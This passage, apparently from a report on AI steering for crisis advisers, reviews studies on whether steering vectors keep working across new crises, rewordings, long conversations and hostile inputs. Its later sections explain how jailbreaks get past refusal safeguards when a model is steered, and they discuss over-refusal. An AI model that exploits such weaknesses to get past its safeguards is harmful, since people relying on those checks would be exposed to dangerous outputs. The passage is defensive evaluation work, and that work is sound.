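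The ten are anti-steerable cases, meaning inputs on which steering moves the output the opposite way from the one intended. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked for such cases in 40 sets of two-choice questions, mostly about a model's opinions, personality and attitudes to its own situation. They built a vector for each set from 40% of its questions and tested it on another 50%, using Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. For each test question they measured

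preference = score of the wanted answer − score of the unwanted answer

where the scores are the model's raw numbers before it converts them into probabilities. They repeated this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line through the results. The slope of the line is the steerability, or the change in preference per unit of steering strength. A steerability of 2 means that each unit of strength multiplies the odds of the wanted answer by about 7.4, which is e². If the steerability is negative, the question is anti-steerable.

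For every behaviour, steerability varied widely between questions and was negative for some, meaning that steering shifted the model's answers the wrong way. In several sets, this happened on almost half of the questions. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment on Llama-2-7B with 36 sets. Steering at a strength of 1 shifted answers the wrong way on about a third of all test questions, from 3% in the best set to 50% in the worst.

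In Tan and colleagues' study, one of the ten least steerable datasets on Llama asked about willingness to use physical force for benevolent goals. Of the study's 40 datasets, this is probably the closest to crisis advice. It is only one dataset on one old model, but it suggests that restraint may not be easy to steer.

These counts can also make steering look worse than it is, because they treat a tiny shift the same as a large one. A shift in the wrong direction often leaves the model's answer unchanged, so the finding doesn't mean that steering made a third of the answers worse.

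Steering can fail on many inputs even when average results look good. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) steered six models on 12 simple tasks, such as putting verbs into the past tense, using the best layer and strength for each. Steering lowered a model's average accuracy on a task at most 1% of the time, but the paper notes that it could still have pushed many individual inputs the wrong way.

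### Why some inputs move the wrong way

One explanation is that the pairs of examples behind a vector disagree about the direction. Suppose that two pairs of memos about border clashes each give an activation difference of (2, 1), while a pair about a false warning of attack gives (−2, 1). The steering vector is the average of the three, about (0.67, 1). To see what this does to a false warning, multiply it by that pair's own difference, number by number, and add the results:

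0.67 × (−2) + 1 × 1 ≈ −0.33

The result is negative, so the vector moves false warnings slightly away from restraint, even though one of them helped to build it.

Braun and colleagues measured this agreement as the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the steering vector. Sets with more agreement had larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable cases. The same was true of sets in which the activations for wanted and unwanted answers formed two clearly separate groups along the steering direction. The two measures are correlated, so they may reflect the same property. In his thesis, Braun concludes that steering is unreliable because a single direction is too simple to represent many behaviours.

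If that is right, collecting more examples of the same kind won't help. When Braun and colleagues used 200 or more examples, a fresh sample gave almost exactly the same vector. An agency would learn more by building a separate restraint vector for each type of crisis and comparing their directions. Large differences would be a reason to doubt that one vector could serve for all crises, but not proof that it couldn't. Vectors built from the same questions in different prompt formats sometimes pointed in very different directions (the lowest cosine similarity was 0.07) and still worked about equally well.

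A vector can also encode features unrelated to the behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that steerability often depended on whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, or was "Yes" or "No", even though they had balanced these labels in the examples. In some datasets, this explained much of the variation in steerability between questions. A restraint vector built from official memos might similarly encode their length or formality, and so work badly on a short, informal message written in a hurry.

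Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, propose a different explanation, based on curvature. The layers after the point of steering amplify a few "sharp directions" far more than the rest, and the amount of amplification varies erratically from input to input. To find these directions, Azizi and colleagues define a loss that is high when the steered model is unlikely to begin its answer with a wanted word. They then calculate how sharply the loss curves as the steering vector changes in each direction, averaged over 12 prompts.

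Only 1% to 5% of a standard vector's squared length lay in the sharp directions, but a small part can have a large effect. Take a vector of length 1 with 2% of its squared length in a sharp direction. The sharp part has a length of √0.02, or about 0.14, and the rest a length of about 0.99. Suppose that the later layers leave the rest unchanged but multiply the sharp part by 10 on some inputs and by −10 on others. The total effect is then

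0.99 + 1.4 ≈ 2.4, or 0.99 − 1.4 ≈ −0.4

so inputs of the second kind are anti-steerable. Removing the sharp part gives an effect of 0.99 on both.

Azizi and colleagues tested this on three models of seven to eight billion parameters. They first steered with the sharp part alone and report that it pushed 53% to 100% of inputs the wrong way, depending on the model, behaviour and layer. Random vectors did the same to 60% to 86% of inputs in most conditions, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. Their measure seems to count any input where the unwanted first word is more likely than the wanted one, without subtracting the unsteered model's preference.

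Their results on complete answers are more convincing. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B refused 78% of harmful requests. A standard vector meant to increase refusals lowered the rate to between 36% and 44%, depending on the layer, so here even the average effect was the opposite of the intended one. With the sharp part removed, the same vector raised refusals to between 88% and 98%. Reversing the original vector didn't work as well. Across three behaviours, the cleaned vector beat the standard one in all 25 comparisons.

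The test prompts in these experiments were new but came from the same tasks as the examples. Because the amplification depends on the input, an unfamiliar crisis might have different sharp directions. In that case, cleaning a vector using prompts about border clashes would offer little protection in a false alarm.

### From one situation to another

Tan and colleagues also tested their vectors under a mild distribution shift. They added an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as telling the model that humans were watching it, and applied a vector built without that instruction. The sets that were easiest to steer without the instruction tended to be the easiest with it, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Testing a vector in advance on familiar inputs therefore gives some indication of whether it will work on slightly different ones.

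The effect was weaker on average, though, and vectors carried over less well when the unsteered model behaved differently in the two settings. That relationship was weak (correlations of −0.26 and −0.46), but it matters because steering is meant to correct a crisis adviser where it behaves unusually badly, and a vector built on its ordinary behaviour is least likely to carry over there. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 became far more forceful under a deadline. If an open-weight model changed that much, a vector built from scenarios without deadlines might do little to restrain it. Going from a border clash to an unprecedented crisis is also a much larger change than adding one sentence to a prompt.

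Research on models that control robots gives some grounds for optimism. *DiMaS* (2026) steered such models from new starting positions in familiar tasks, on tasks held out when building the vector, and on a separate group of tasks. The effect persisted in all three cases, and building the vector from several tasks helped. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) found something similar for a probe, a simple model that reads information from activations without changing them, which estimated how far a robot had got with its task. With the best choice of training tasks, the probe explained 39% of the variation in progress on unseen tasks after training on one task, 71% after two and about 85% after eight.

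So a vector built from eight types of crisis should carry over better than one built only from border clashes. The choice of those eight types could matter a lot, because the probe's results still depended heavily on which tasks were in its training set. Robot tasks are also probably more alike than crises are.

### Repairs

*Genesis Steering* (2026) tries to improve steering by choosing better examples. It ranks candidates from seven datasets by estimates of whether each text was in the model's training data, and builds the vector from 128 examples of each kind. On one model with eight billion parameters, the vector's score was close to perfect. But that score covers all the steering strengths tried, and an agency would use only one strength, fixed beforehand.

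A method called COBRAS, by Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, deals with unfamiliar inputs directly. It calculates a separate steering direction for each activation and reduces the strength when a prompt is unlike the examples. For each new prompt, the software works out *r*, the share of a set of familiar prompts that are more like the examples than the new one is. It then multiplies the strength by

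gate = (1 − *r*) / (1 − *p*), or 1 if that is smaller

where *p* is a cut-off that the operator chooses. With a cut-off of 0.8, a prompt that is less like the examples than 90% of the familiar ones gets half the usual strength, and a prompt that is less like them than all the familiar ones gets no steering.

Dalili and colleagues tested COBRAS on four models with seven to eight billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, COBRAS raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 43% to 68% on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 65% to 70% on Qwen2.5-7B. They then applied the steering they had built on TruthfulQA to tests of trivia, general knowledge and mathematics. Accuracy stayed close to that of the unsteered models, while several rival methods lowered it substantially.

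The second result shows only that steering did little damage to other abilities, although Dalili and colleagues describe it as performance under distribution shift. It doesn't show that the intended behaviour carried over to unfamiliar inputs, and the gate makes this less likely because it weakens the steering on those inputs. Weakening it is sensible for a chatbot answering a maths question, but a crisis adviser with the same gate would go back to its unsteered behaviour in the most unfamiliar crises.

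The gate's score might be more useful if the software used it to warn the official that a request is unlike anything used to build the vector, rather than to turn the steering off without notice. The official could then give the advice less weight or go without it. The warning would also need testing, since a new crisis might produce activations similar to those from the examples used to build the vector.

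### Other models and larger ones

A steering vector made for one model doesn't transfer to another, but the method used to make it might. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 open-weight models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods compress examples of a task, such as translation, into a vector that researchers add to the model's activations or substitute for them. Their success varied greatly between models, with many showing no improvement and some getting worse.

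The third method, DoLa, changes next-token probabilities by comparing the last layer's prediction with an earlier layer's. Its inventors had reported results only for the first Llama family. Da Silva and colleagues confirmed that DoLa helps there, raising the seven-billion-parameter model's score on one measure of truthfulness from 26% to 32%. Of the nine other models they tried, only Pythia clearly improved. Qwen 2 72B fell from 44% to 39%, even though they had tuned the settings separately for each model.

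The standard method, which adds an average difference, seems to behave more consistently across models than these methods do. Tan and colleagues found that behaviours that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in others. The rank correlation was 0.77 between their two main models, and between 0.75 and 0.80 for Llama-3.1-70B and three smaller models. An agency that changed models could therefore guess which behaviours would be hard to steer, but would have to measure the size of the effect again.

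It is less clear whether larger models are easier to steer, as the *Science* paper on concept vectors claims. The correlations don't show this, because the 70-billion-parameter model could have been easier to steer on every behaviour and still have ranked them in the same order. *Steerable but Not Decodable* found that steering worked best on tasks the unsteered model already did fairly well. This fits the claim if steering relies on abilities a model already has, since larger models should have more of them. However, DoLa gave no clear gain on any of the three models with 70 billion parameters or more.

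Average effects may well grow with model size, but nobody seems to have shown that the share of anti-steerable cases shrinks, and that share matters more in a crisis. The models tested are also old. Even the 2026 papers on curvature and COBRAS used models released in 2024 or earlier with at most eight billion parameters, which are far less capable than the ones the Pentagon uses now. A newer model might represent restraint more consistently, which would make steering more reliable. But it might also respond to finer details of a crisis, which might make a single vector less reliable.

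### A test on held-out crises

A restraint vector would probably still help on average in an unfamiliar crisis, but it would make a substantial minority of cases worse. This is a guess based on results from two-choice questions, refusals and robot tasks, and researchers could test it directly.

Researchers would start by writing scenarios of, say, eight types, such as a border clash, a collision at sea, a false warning of attack and a cyberattack on a power grid. The 76 escalation scenarios of Jensen and colleagues would be a good source. Because crises lack agreed right answers, a panel of experts would mark the options they considered clearly wrong in each scenario, and the researchers would keep only the scenarios on which most of the experts agreed. In some scenarios, doing nothing should be a clearly wrong option, so that a vector that makes the model always recommend restraint can't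 get a perfect score.

The researchers would build the vector on six of the eight types and hold out the other two entirely. They should repeat this for all 28 possible held-out pairs, because a single pair could make the vector look much better or worse than it is. They could also build vectors from only two or four types to find out how much variety helps.

Each held-out scenario would come in several versions, with different countries, higher stakes, a deadline of a few minutes, or missing and contradictory reports. The researchers would change these features one at a time and then together, because in Payne's games the effect of a deadline could not be separated from the effect of the story around it. They would choose the layer, vector and strength using only the six scenario types the steering was built on, and keep them the same throughout. For comparison, they would run the same scenarios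 with no steering, with a random vector of the same length, and with a written instruction to show restraint.

The basic measure would be the probability that the model recommends a clearly wrong option. If an open-weight model picks from a list of options without reasoning first, researchers can read this probability directly from the model, which avoids the noise of comparing single answers. If the model reasons first, they need to run each scenario many times to estimate the probability. To exclude trivial shifts, they could say steering made a case worse only if it raised the probability by at least five percentage points.

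The report would give the average change and the share of cases made worse, overall and for each held-out type. Suppose steering makes 4% of cases worse on the types used to build the vector and 10% on the held-out types. If the held-out rate is about 10% for every type, the vector is somewhat unreliable everywhere. If it is 45% for false warnings and 5% for each of the other seven types, the overall rate is still 10%, but an agency would know not to use the vector when the main question is whether an attack is real.

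A hospital could run the same test by holding out whole categories of complaint, such as chest pain or poisoning, and a helpline could do it by holding out kinds of disclosure. Triage would again be the easiest place to start.

Proponents of steering should lose confidence if the share of cases it makes worse rises sharply on held-out types, if those cases are concentrated in the versions with deadlines, or if the random vector does about as well as theirs. Those who prefer prompts should reconsider if the written instruction makes clearly more held-out cases worse than the steering vector does.

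People who want to keep model advice out of crises would be harder to persuade, because someone had to think of all eight types of crisis in advance. The researchers could partly answer this objection by keeping the operating point fixed and asking outside experts to write new types of crisis in which they expect the vector to fail. If the share of cases that steering made worse stayed low over several rounds, it would be hard to argue that tests provide no evidence about new situations. If the experts needed only an afternoon to find a type on which the vector fails, the agency should assume that it could also fail in a real crisis.

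## Whether steering survives changes in the wording of the request

A restraint vector that works on new types of crisis could still fail when someone phrases the question differently. News of the same border clash may reach a crisis adviser as a staff memo, a duty officer's abbreviated message or a machine translation of an ally's report. An office may change its request template halfway through the crisis, and by the second day the question may follow a very long message history. Wording also varies in hospitals, where a nurse, a paramedic and a relative may each describe the same patient's chest pain differently.

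Prompt variation means a change in wording, format, language, role or order that should not change the right answer. Unsteered models often change their answers anyway, as Shrivastava and colleagues found when they reworded their wargame prompts. Terrill (2026), in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*, reports that about half of the commercial models Vals AI tested identified targets when asked, and almost all did when told it was for a game. Steering might reduce this sensitivity, leave it unchanged or increase it.

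### A benchmark with a fixed operating point

*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It tests six open-weight models, with two to 13 billion parameters, on eight behaviours, including refusal, hallucination (making up facts) and a wish to survive. Every question has two possible answers. The study compares four ways of making a steering vector: contrastive activation addition, a simplified form of inference-time intervention, and two methods based on the direction in which the examples vary most.

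For each model, they chose a layer and tried a range of strengths on calibration questions, which they kept separate from the test questions. They then froze the best setting for every later test. Their two main measures are

control = average probability that the model gives to the wanted answer

retention = control after a change / control before it

A method must pass three gates. The first requires control of at least 0.70, a gain of at least 0.15 over the unsteered model, an accuracy gain of at least 0.05, and an effect that varies little between questions. The second allows average accuracy on four general tests to fall by at most two percentage points. The third requires retention of at least 0.80 in the worst of six stress tests.

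One stress test tells the model that an AI governance body is evaluating whether steering vectors work on it. Another gives it a rule to follow, such as always siding with humans. A third relabels the answers from A and B to 1 and 2, a fourth translates the questions into Chinese, and a fifth encodes them in Base64, which turns text into letters and digits that people can't read. The last keeps the questions unchanged but builds the vector from as little as 5% of the usual examples. Only the relabelling and the translation are clearly prompt variations in the sense above, since a role or a rule could be a good reason to answer differently.

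The table shows control on the refusal questions with contrastive activation addition.

| Model | Unsteered, original wording | Steered, original wording | Role | Rule | Relabelled answers | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
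| Gemma-7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Relabelling the answers made little difference. Translation lowered control by 0.05 to 0.10 on three models. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, this left control no higher than the unsteered model's score in English. Building the vector from a tenth of the examples changed control by at most 0.03. The accuracies on these questions come in steps of 0.02, which suggests about 50 questions per behaviour, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

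On the hallucination questions, Llama-2-7B-Chat seems to show a larger loss, but its figures for the original wording may be wrong. The paper reports that contrastive activation addition raised control from 0.59 to 0.78 with the original wording, but that control was only 0.67 with the role text and 0.72 with relabelled answers. All 15 of the model's hallucination figures for the original wording are identical to its figures for another behaviour, willingness to accept a new goal, which looks like a copying error. One of the other methods scores 0.36 with the original wording and between 0.60 and 0.70 in four of the stress tests. Rewording is unlikely to help that much every time, so the original figures probably belong to the other behaviour. On Gemma-7B, where the figures look sound, control on hallucination fell from 0.80 to 0.75 with the role text and to 0.78 with relabelled answers.

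### What the gates can't show

Ding and colleagues publish verdicts for refusal only, covering two methods on four models. All eight combinations of method and model failed the first gate, before any change in wording. If we apply the same thresholds to the paper's figures for all eight behaviours and four methods, none of the 128 combinations passes, although one misses by only 0.01. On every model, contrastive activation addition passed the second gate and inference-time intervention failed it.

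Seven of the eight combinations also failed the third gate, and the paper concludes that steering is brittle under even mild changes to the prompt. The retention measure doesn't support such a strong conclusion. With two possible answers, a model that guesses at random scores about 0.50. On the Base64 questions, every combination had a control score between 0.46 and 0.51, probably because these older models couldn't decode the text. The only combination to pass, contrastive activation addition on Gemma-7B, scored 0.48 on those questions. It passed because its original score was only 0.58, which made its retention 0.83 (0.48 / 0.58). Llama-2-7B-Chat scored slightly higher, at 0.51, but failed because its original score was 0.77. Without the Base64 test, seven of the eight would have passed.

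The paper gives no unsteered scores for the changed prompts, which is a more basic problem. The role text raised control on Llama-2-13B-Chat from 0.75 to 0.86, but it might also have made the unsteered model refuse more often. Retention compares two steered scores, so it does not separate the effect of the wording from any change in the effect of steering.

The benchmark's tests also differ greatly from advising in a crisis. Its models date from 2023 and 2024, and they choose between two short answers, which is much simpler than writing advice. A newer model would probably handle translated or encoded text better, but a steering vector might not work any better on such text.

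### Why the effect depends on the prompt

Ding and colleagues also measured how steering changed the activation at a fixed layer for each question, and compared that change with the average change over all questions. With contrastive activation addition on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average cosine similarity was below 0.3, even though the vector and strength were the same every time. The layers between the steered layer and the measured one had turned the same addition into quite different changes, depending on the question. We would expect this from the toy model's nonlinear layer, and it is why Ding and colleagues say that steering depends on the prompt.

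More uniform changes don't guarantee better control, though. For inference-time intervention on Llama-2-13B-Chat, the similarity rose from 0.60 to 0.91 when the questions were in Base64, but control fell to chance. Ding and colleagues treat these measurements as preliminary and say their interpretation may not hold for every model and method.

*What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026), which studies storing what a user has said as a change in activations, offers a related explanation. When an instruction is in the prompt, the model computes its effect separately for each question. A stored vector is a fixed average of those effects, so it keeps only what they have in common.

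Suppose an agency's prompt includes the instruction "recommend a threat only if the adversary has already moved forces". The instruction might raise the model's score for restraint by 2 when no forces have moved and lower it by 1 when they have. A steering vector averaged over equal numbers of both cases would add 0.5 in each, making the model slightly more restrained whether or not the adversary has moved forces. Changes in wording could cause a similar problem if a terse message and a long memo need different adjustments to produce the same advice.

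### Choosing the layer for each prompt

One response is to adapt the steering to each prompt. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) kept the strength fixed but chose the layer separately for each prompt. They used 13 of the behaviours that Tan and colleagues studied, on the same two models. For every training question, they steered at each layer and recorded which one worked best. On average, the best layer was 3.8 layers away from the single layer they would otherwise have used in Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, and 6.5 away in Qwen-1.5-14B, which has 40.

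They then trained a small network to predict the best layer from a numerical summary of the prompt's meaning. They trained it only on prompts with the standard wording and tested it on four variants. Each variant adds a sentence for or against the behaviour, such as a statement that the model does or doesn't subscribe to a certain moral philosophy. The added sentence appears either in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or before the user's question. The table shows the share of questions on which contrastive activation addition moved the answer in the intended direction.

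| Added sentence | Llama, one layer | Llama, layer chosen per prompt | Qwen, one layer | Qwen, layer chosen per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| For, system prompt | 75% | 79% | 78% | 83% |
| Against, system prompt | 74% | 78% | 69% | 72% |
| For, user prompt | 75% | 78% | 77% | 80% |
| Against, user prompt | 70% | 74% | 69% | 71% |

Choosing the layer helped in every row, so the reply has some merit, but the added sentences still made steering less reliable. On Llama, adding one shrank the advantage from about nine percentage points to three or four. On Qwen, a sentence against the behaviour nearly doubled the share of anti-steerable cases, from 15% to 28% or 29%, even with the layer chosen per prompt. These sentences argue for or against the behaviour, so a neutral rewording might weaken steering less.

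Gadgil and colleagues got better results by also calculating a separate vector for each prompt. On Llama, steering then worked in the intended direction on at least 93% of questions in all four variants. On Qwen, the figure ranged from 75% to 91%.

They also tested a newer and larger model, Qwen3-32B, but only with the standard wording. With a single layer, contrastive activation addition moved just 52% of answers in the intended direction, and choosing the layer raised this to 78%. If 52% is typical of newer models, an agency that used the standard method with one layer would do little better than chance. This is only one model, but the result counts against the hope that larger models will be easier to steer.

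An agency could set the rule for choosing a layer in advance, so it wouldn't have to retune anything during a crisis. But it would have to test the rule as well as the vector, because a reworded question might lead the software to pick a different layer. The best version sends each prompt to an OpenAI service for the summary, which an agency couldn't do with classified messages. An open-weight substitute worked slightly less well.

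### Long conversations

Proponents of steering expect it to outlast a written instruction in a long conversation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tests this over 20 turns with Qwen3-8B and five of the AxBench concepts. After an ordinary first request, the user sends a fixed series of follow-ups that depend on earlier turns. The score is the share of replies that express the concept and read fluently.

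An instruction in the system prompt faded from 91% to 71%. Contrastive activation addition did much worse, falling from 36% to 10% as the model got stuck repeating itself. The researchers had chosen its settings using only the first turn. Adding the same vector on every turn therefore doesn't always produce the same result. The effects probably build up because the model reuses its stored calculations from earlier turns, which steering has already altered.

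The paper's own steering method fell only from 93% to 80% and was outperforming the prompt by the end. *DIAL*, the trained method that steers according to a written instruction, also weakened, scoring 0.65 lower on a scale from 0 to 2 from the second to the tenth turn than when the same requests came alone. Training it on longer conversations mostly solved this. The version trained this way stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout, while the original had fallen to 0.75 by the tenth turn.

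Steering can outlast an instruction in a long conversation, but the evidence for this comes from newer, trained methods, not the standard one. Keeping a topic in a chat is also much easier than keeping advice restrained through two days of contradictory reports. Neither result shows that steering would outlast an instruction the operator repeats on every turn.

### A crossed test

To find out whether steering still works when a request is reworded, researchers need to test every wording with and without steering. They would start with one crisis and ask people who do the job, such as duty officers or triage nurses, to describe it in their own words. Experts would then check that each version contains the same facts and calls for the same answer, because a translation that drops a date, for example, changes the facts as well as the wording. The researchers would use the same layer, vector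 and strength throughout.

Here is an invented result for one crisis, with 200 runs in each condition. Each percentage is the share of runs in which the model recommends an option the experts consider clearly wrong.

| Wording | Unsteered | Steered | Effect of steering (95% margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff memo | 30% | 12% | −18 points (± 8) |
| Abbreviated message | 42% | 24% | −18 points (± 9) |
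| Translated report | 24% | 21% | −3 points (± 8) |
| Long message history | 36% | 39% | +3 points (± 9) |

The unsteered column shows the effect of wording alone. The last column shows the effect of steering for each wording, and differences between its rows show whether that effect depends on the wording.

The steered error rates alone don't show how much steering helped. Steering removed 18 points of error on both the memo and the abbreviated message, but the message's steered error rate is still twice the memo's (24% against 12%) because the message was harder for the model even without steering. Steering hardly helped on the translated report, yet its steered error rate of 21% is slightly lower than the message's. A retention score, which divides the steered model's success rate on a reworded request by its success rate on the memo, also ranks the translation above the message. The steered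 model avoids a clearly wrong option in 88% of runs on the memo, 76% on the message and 79% on the translation, so retention is 0.86 for the message and 0.90 for the translation.

The margins show how much of this could be chance. For two error rates *p* and *q*, each measured over *n* runs, the standard error of the difference is

√[(*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)) / *n*]

and the 95% margin is about twice that. The +3 for the long history is well within its margin, so the result wouldn't show that steering made the advice worse there, only that it gave no clear benefit. The gap of 15 points between the effects on the memo and on the translation has a standard error of about 5.8 points, so it is probably real. With five runs per condition, as in the benchmark of Jensen and colleagues, the standard error would be about 36 points, and the test could not tell a vector that works in every wording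 from one that works only on memos.

A result from a single crisis might also not apply to others. Testing fifty crises, with 20 runs of each per condition, would take 8,000 runs instead of 1,600 and would reduce the part of the standard error from random variation between runs to about 2.6 points. The researchers would also have to account for real differences between crises. They should test a written instruction with the same wordings, because an agency would want to know whether steering or the instruction varies less.

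If steering turned out to work only on memos, the obvious fix would be to build the vector from examples in many wordings and test it on wordings left out of those examples.

Long conversations need two versions of the test. In the first, the steered and unsteered models receive the same transcript and answer only the last question, which isolates the effect of steering on that answer. In the second, steering is on from the start, so the model reads its earlier steered replies before writing each new one. The second version is closer to real use, and repetition would show up there.

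The design in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) would be a good starting point for a helpline. In each of 40 conversations, one copy of a model plays a distressed person seeking support, and a steered copy replies for ten turns. The researchers count how often replies reuse earlier sentences or short phrases. They also count this without steering, because some repetition builds up in any long conversation. A helpline would also need clinicians to rate the replies, because a reply can be fluent and avoid repetition but still leave out a crisis line's number.

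## Whether steering holds against hostile inputs

An adversary has reason to attack a crisis adviser because changing its advice may be easier than changing the crisis itself. A hostile input is text written to make the system fail, unlike harmless rewording, which can weaken steering by accident. An adversary may plant such text in the reports the adviser reads, either as a false claim (such as a missile launch that never happened) or as an instruction to the model. A user may write a jailbreak, a request designed to get past the model's safeguards. Someone could also tamper with the steering vector instead of the text.

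Several studies cover jailbreaks, and all found that steering a model for one purpose can weaken unrelated safeguards. One detailed study examines steering as a defence against planted instructions. Two papers show that tampering with a steering vector is feasible. Planted false facts have received the least attention, although a military adviser would probably face them most often. None of these experiments involved advice in a crisis.

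### Safe on ordinary tests, unsafe on hostile ones

A military adviser that refused to discuss strikes, or a medical one that refused to discuss overdoses, would be of little use. Refusing harmless requests because they sound dangerous is called over-refusal, and an agency might well want to steer a model away from it. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tried this with five steering methods on four models of two to eight billion parameters, to measure whether steering changes only what it is meant to change, a property they call specificity. They designed the steering to preserve refusals of harmful requests, and chose its strength by checking both harmful and harmless requests.

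The table shows their results for the standard method, the difference of averages. The safety score is 1 when a separate model classifies none of the answers as harmful.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety score, plain harmful requests | Safety score, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 92% | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% → 94% | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
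| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% → 100% | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% → 81% | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

Steering reduced over-refusal and mostly preserved general abilities, and the models still refused most plain harmful requests. With jailbreaks, though, all five methods lowered the safety score on all four models, by between 0.05 and 0.30. An agency that tested only plain requests would have missed this drop and approved the steering. Goyal and Daumé found a likely reason. A harmful request with a jailbreak attached produces activations close to those of harmless requests, so steering that makes a model more willing to answer harmless requests also makes it more willing to answer disguised harmful ones.

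In that study, the purpose of the steering was at least related to the safeguard it weakened. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found a similar effect when steering only changed the format of the answers. An existing attack succeeded 20% of the time without steering, 26% with format steering, and 34% with steering that made the model more compliant. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that even steering in random directions raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%.

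### Overlap with refusal

Steering can look safe on plain requests and fail on disguised ones. Suppose a model's activations are points on a plane, where height measures how strongly the model tends to refuse and distance to the right measures how restrained its advice is. The model refuses any request whose activation lies above a height of 1. A restraint vector should point straight to the right, but the one in this example is (1, −0.3), which slopes slightly downwards.

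A plainly harmful request starts at (0, 3). Steering at strength 2 moves it to (2, 2.4), and the model still refuses. A jailbreak lowers the same request to (0, 1.4), where the unsteered model would barely refuse it. The same steering then moves it to (2, 0.8), and the model answers.

The vector's downward slope is its overlap with the direction that governs refusal. Without that overlap, the vector would be (1, 0), which would move both requests sideways and leave the refusals intact. An upward slope would make jailbreaks harder, but it could also raise a harmless request from 0.8 to 1.4, and the model would refuse that too.

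In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) measured this slope in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They built vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. They found each model's refusal direction by subtracting its average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. They then calculated the cosine similarity between each trait vector and the refusal direction. A negative similarity corresponds to a downward slope.

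Without a jailbreak, steering usually changed the success rate of harmful requests by less than 15 percentage points. With simple jailbreaks, it raised the rate by as much as 57 points or lowered it by as much as 50, depending on the trait. For one type of jailbreak, the steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction explained 85% to 91% of the variation between vectors on the five larger models, but only 2% on the smallest. Among the Qwen models, the same overlap was more harmful in larger ones, so a larger model may be riskier to steer.

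A trait's name is a poor guide to how steering towards it affects the success of jailbreaks. Steering towards coordination with other AI systems made jailbreaks less successful, which few people would have guessed. Steering towards restraint could make them more or less successful, so an agency would have to measure the effect.

When Li and colleagues removed the part of each steering vector that lay along the refusal direction, the vector's effect on harmful answers shrank by only about 15% to 25% on the larger models. They suggest that refusal depends on several directions, of which they had removed only one, and that later layers may partly recreate it. Similarly, one of Goyal and Daumé's methods keeps the steering at right angles to the refusal direction, yet the safety score under jailbreaks still fell by 0.09 to 0.25.

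### Removing the harmful component

Two of the same researchers offered a better cure in August 2026. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, search for the direction to remove instead of assuming that it is the known refusal direction. The search starts with a candidate direction, takes the part of the vector that lies along it away, steers the model with the rest, and checks three things:

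- On harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks, the model should be at least as likely to use words of refusal as it is without steering.
- On prompts about the trait, it should write much as it did with the original vector.
- On harmless requests, it should refuse no more often than it does without steering.

The search adjusts the direction to improve the first result and gives the other two more weight whenever they get worse. It produces an ordinary steering vector, so an agency could do all of this before a crisis.

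The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over three traits and seven conditions (plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak). The figure for the worst combination is in brackets.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24.5 (43.5) | 9.0 (20.6) | 1.5 (4.7) |
| Original vector | 35.0 (63.5) | 26.8 (59.5) | 12.5 (51.2) |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6 (61.4) | 18.8 (35.9) | 10.8 (51.4) |
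| Learned direction removed | 15.7 (29.5) | 7.5 (20.3) | 2.3 (8.3) |

The corrected vectors made both Qwen models safer on average than they were without steering, and brought Llama close to its unsteered level of safety. They also held up against three kinds of jailbreak that the search hadn't used. The vectors kept most of their intended effect, although Qwen2.5-14B showed only about three-quarters of it when steered towards a trait.

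At one steering strength, attacks on Llama still succeeded 4.6 points more often than without steering, and false refusals of borderline requests rose by up to 3.2 points over the unsteered model. The search may not find the best direction. Li and Kasneci also chose the three traits because they were the easiest to steer, and restraint may be harder to separate from refusal, since declining to help is a form of restraint.

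Even so, the loss of safeguards looks like a side effect of steering that an agency can mostly repair, but the repair covers only refusal. A crisis adviser should also doubt unconfirmed reports, and it isn't known whether a restraint vector makes a model less likely to do so. Protecting this habit the same way would require examples of a model doubting reports when it should.

### Text planted in reports

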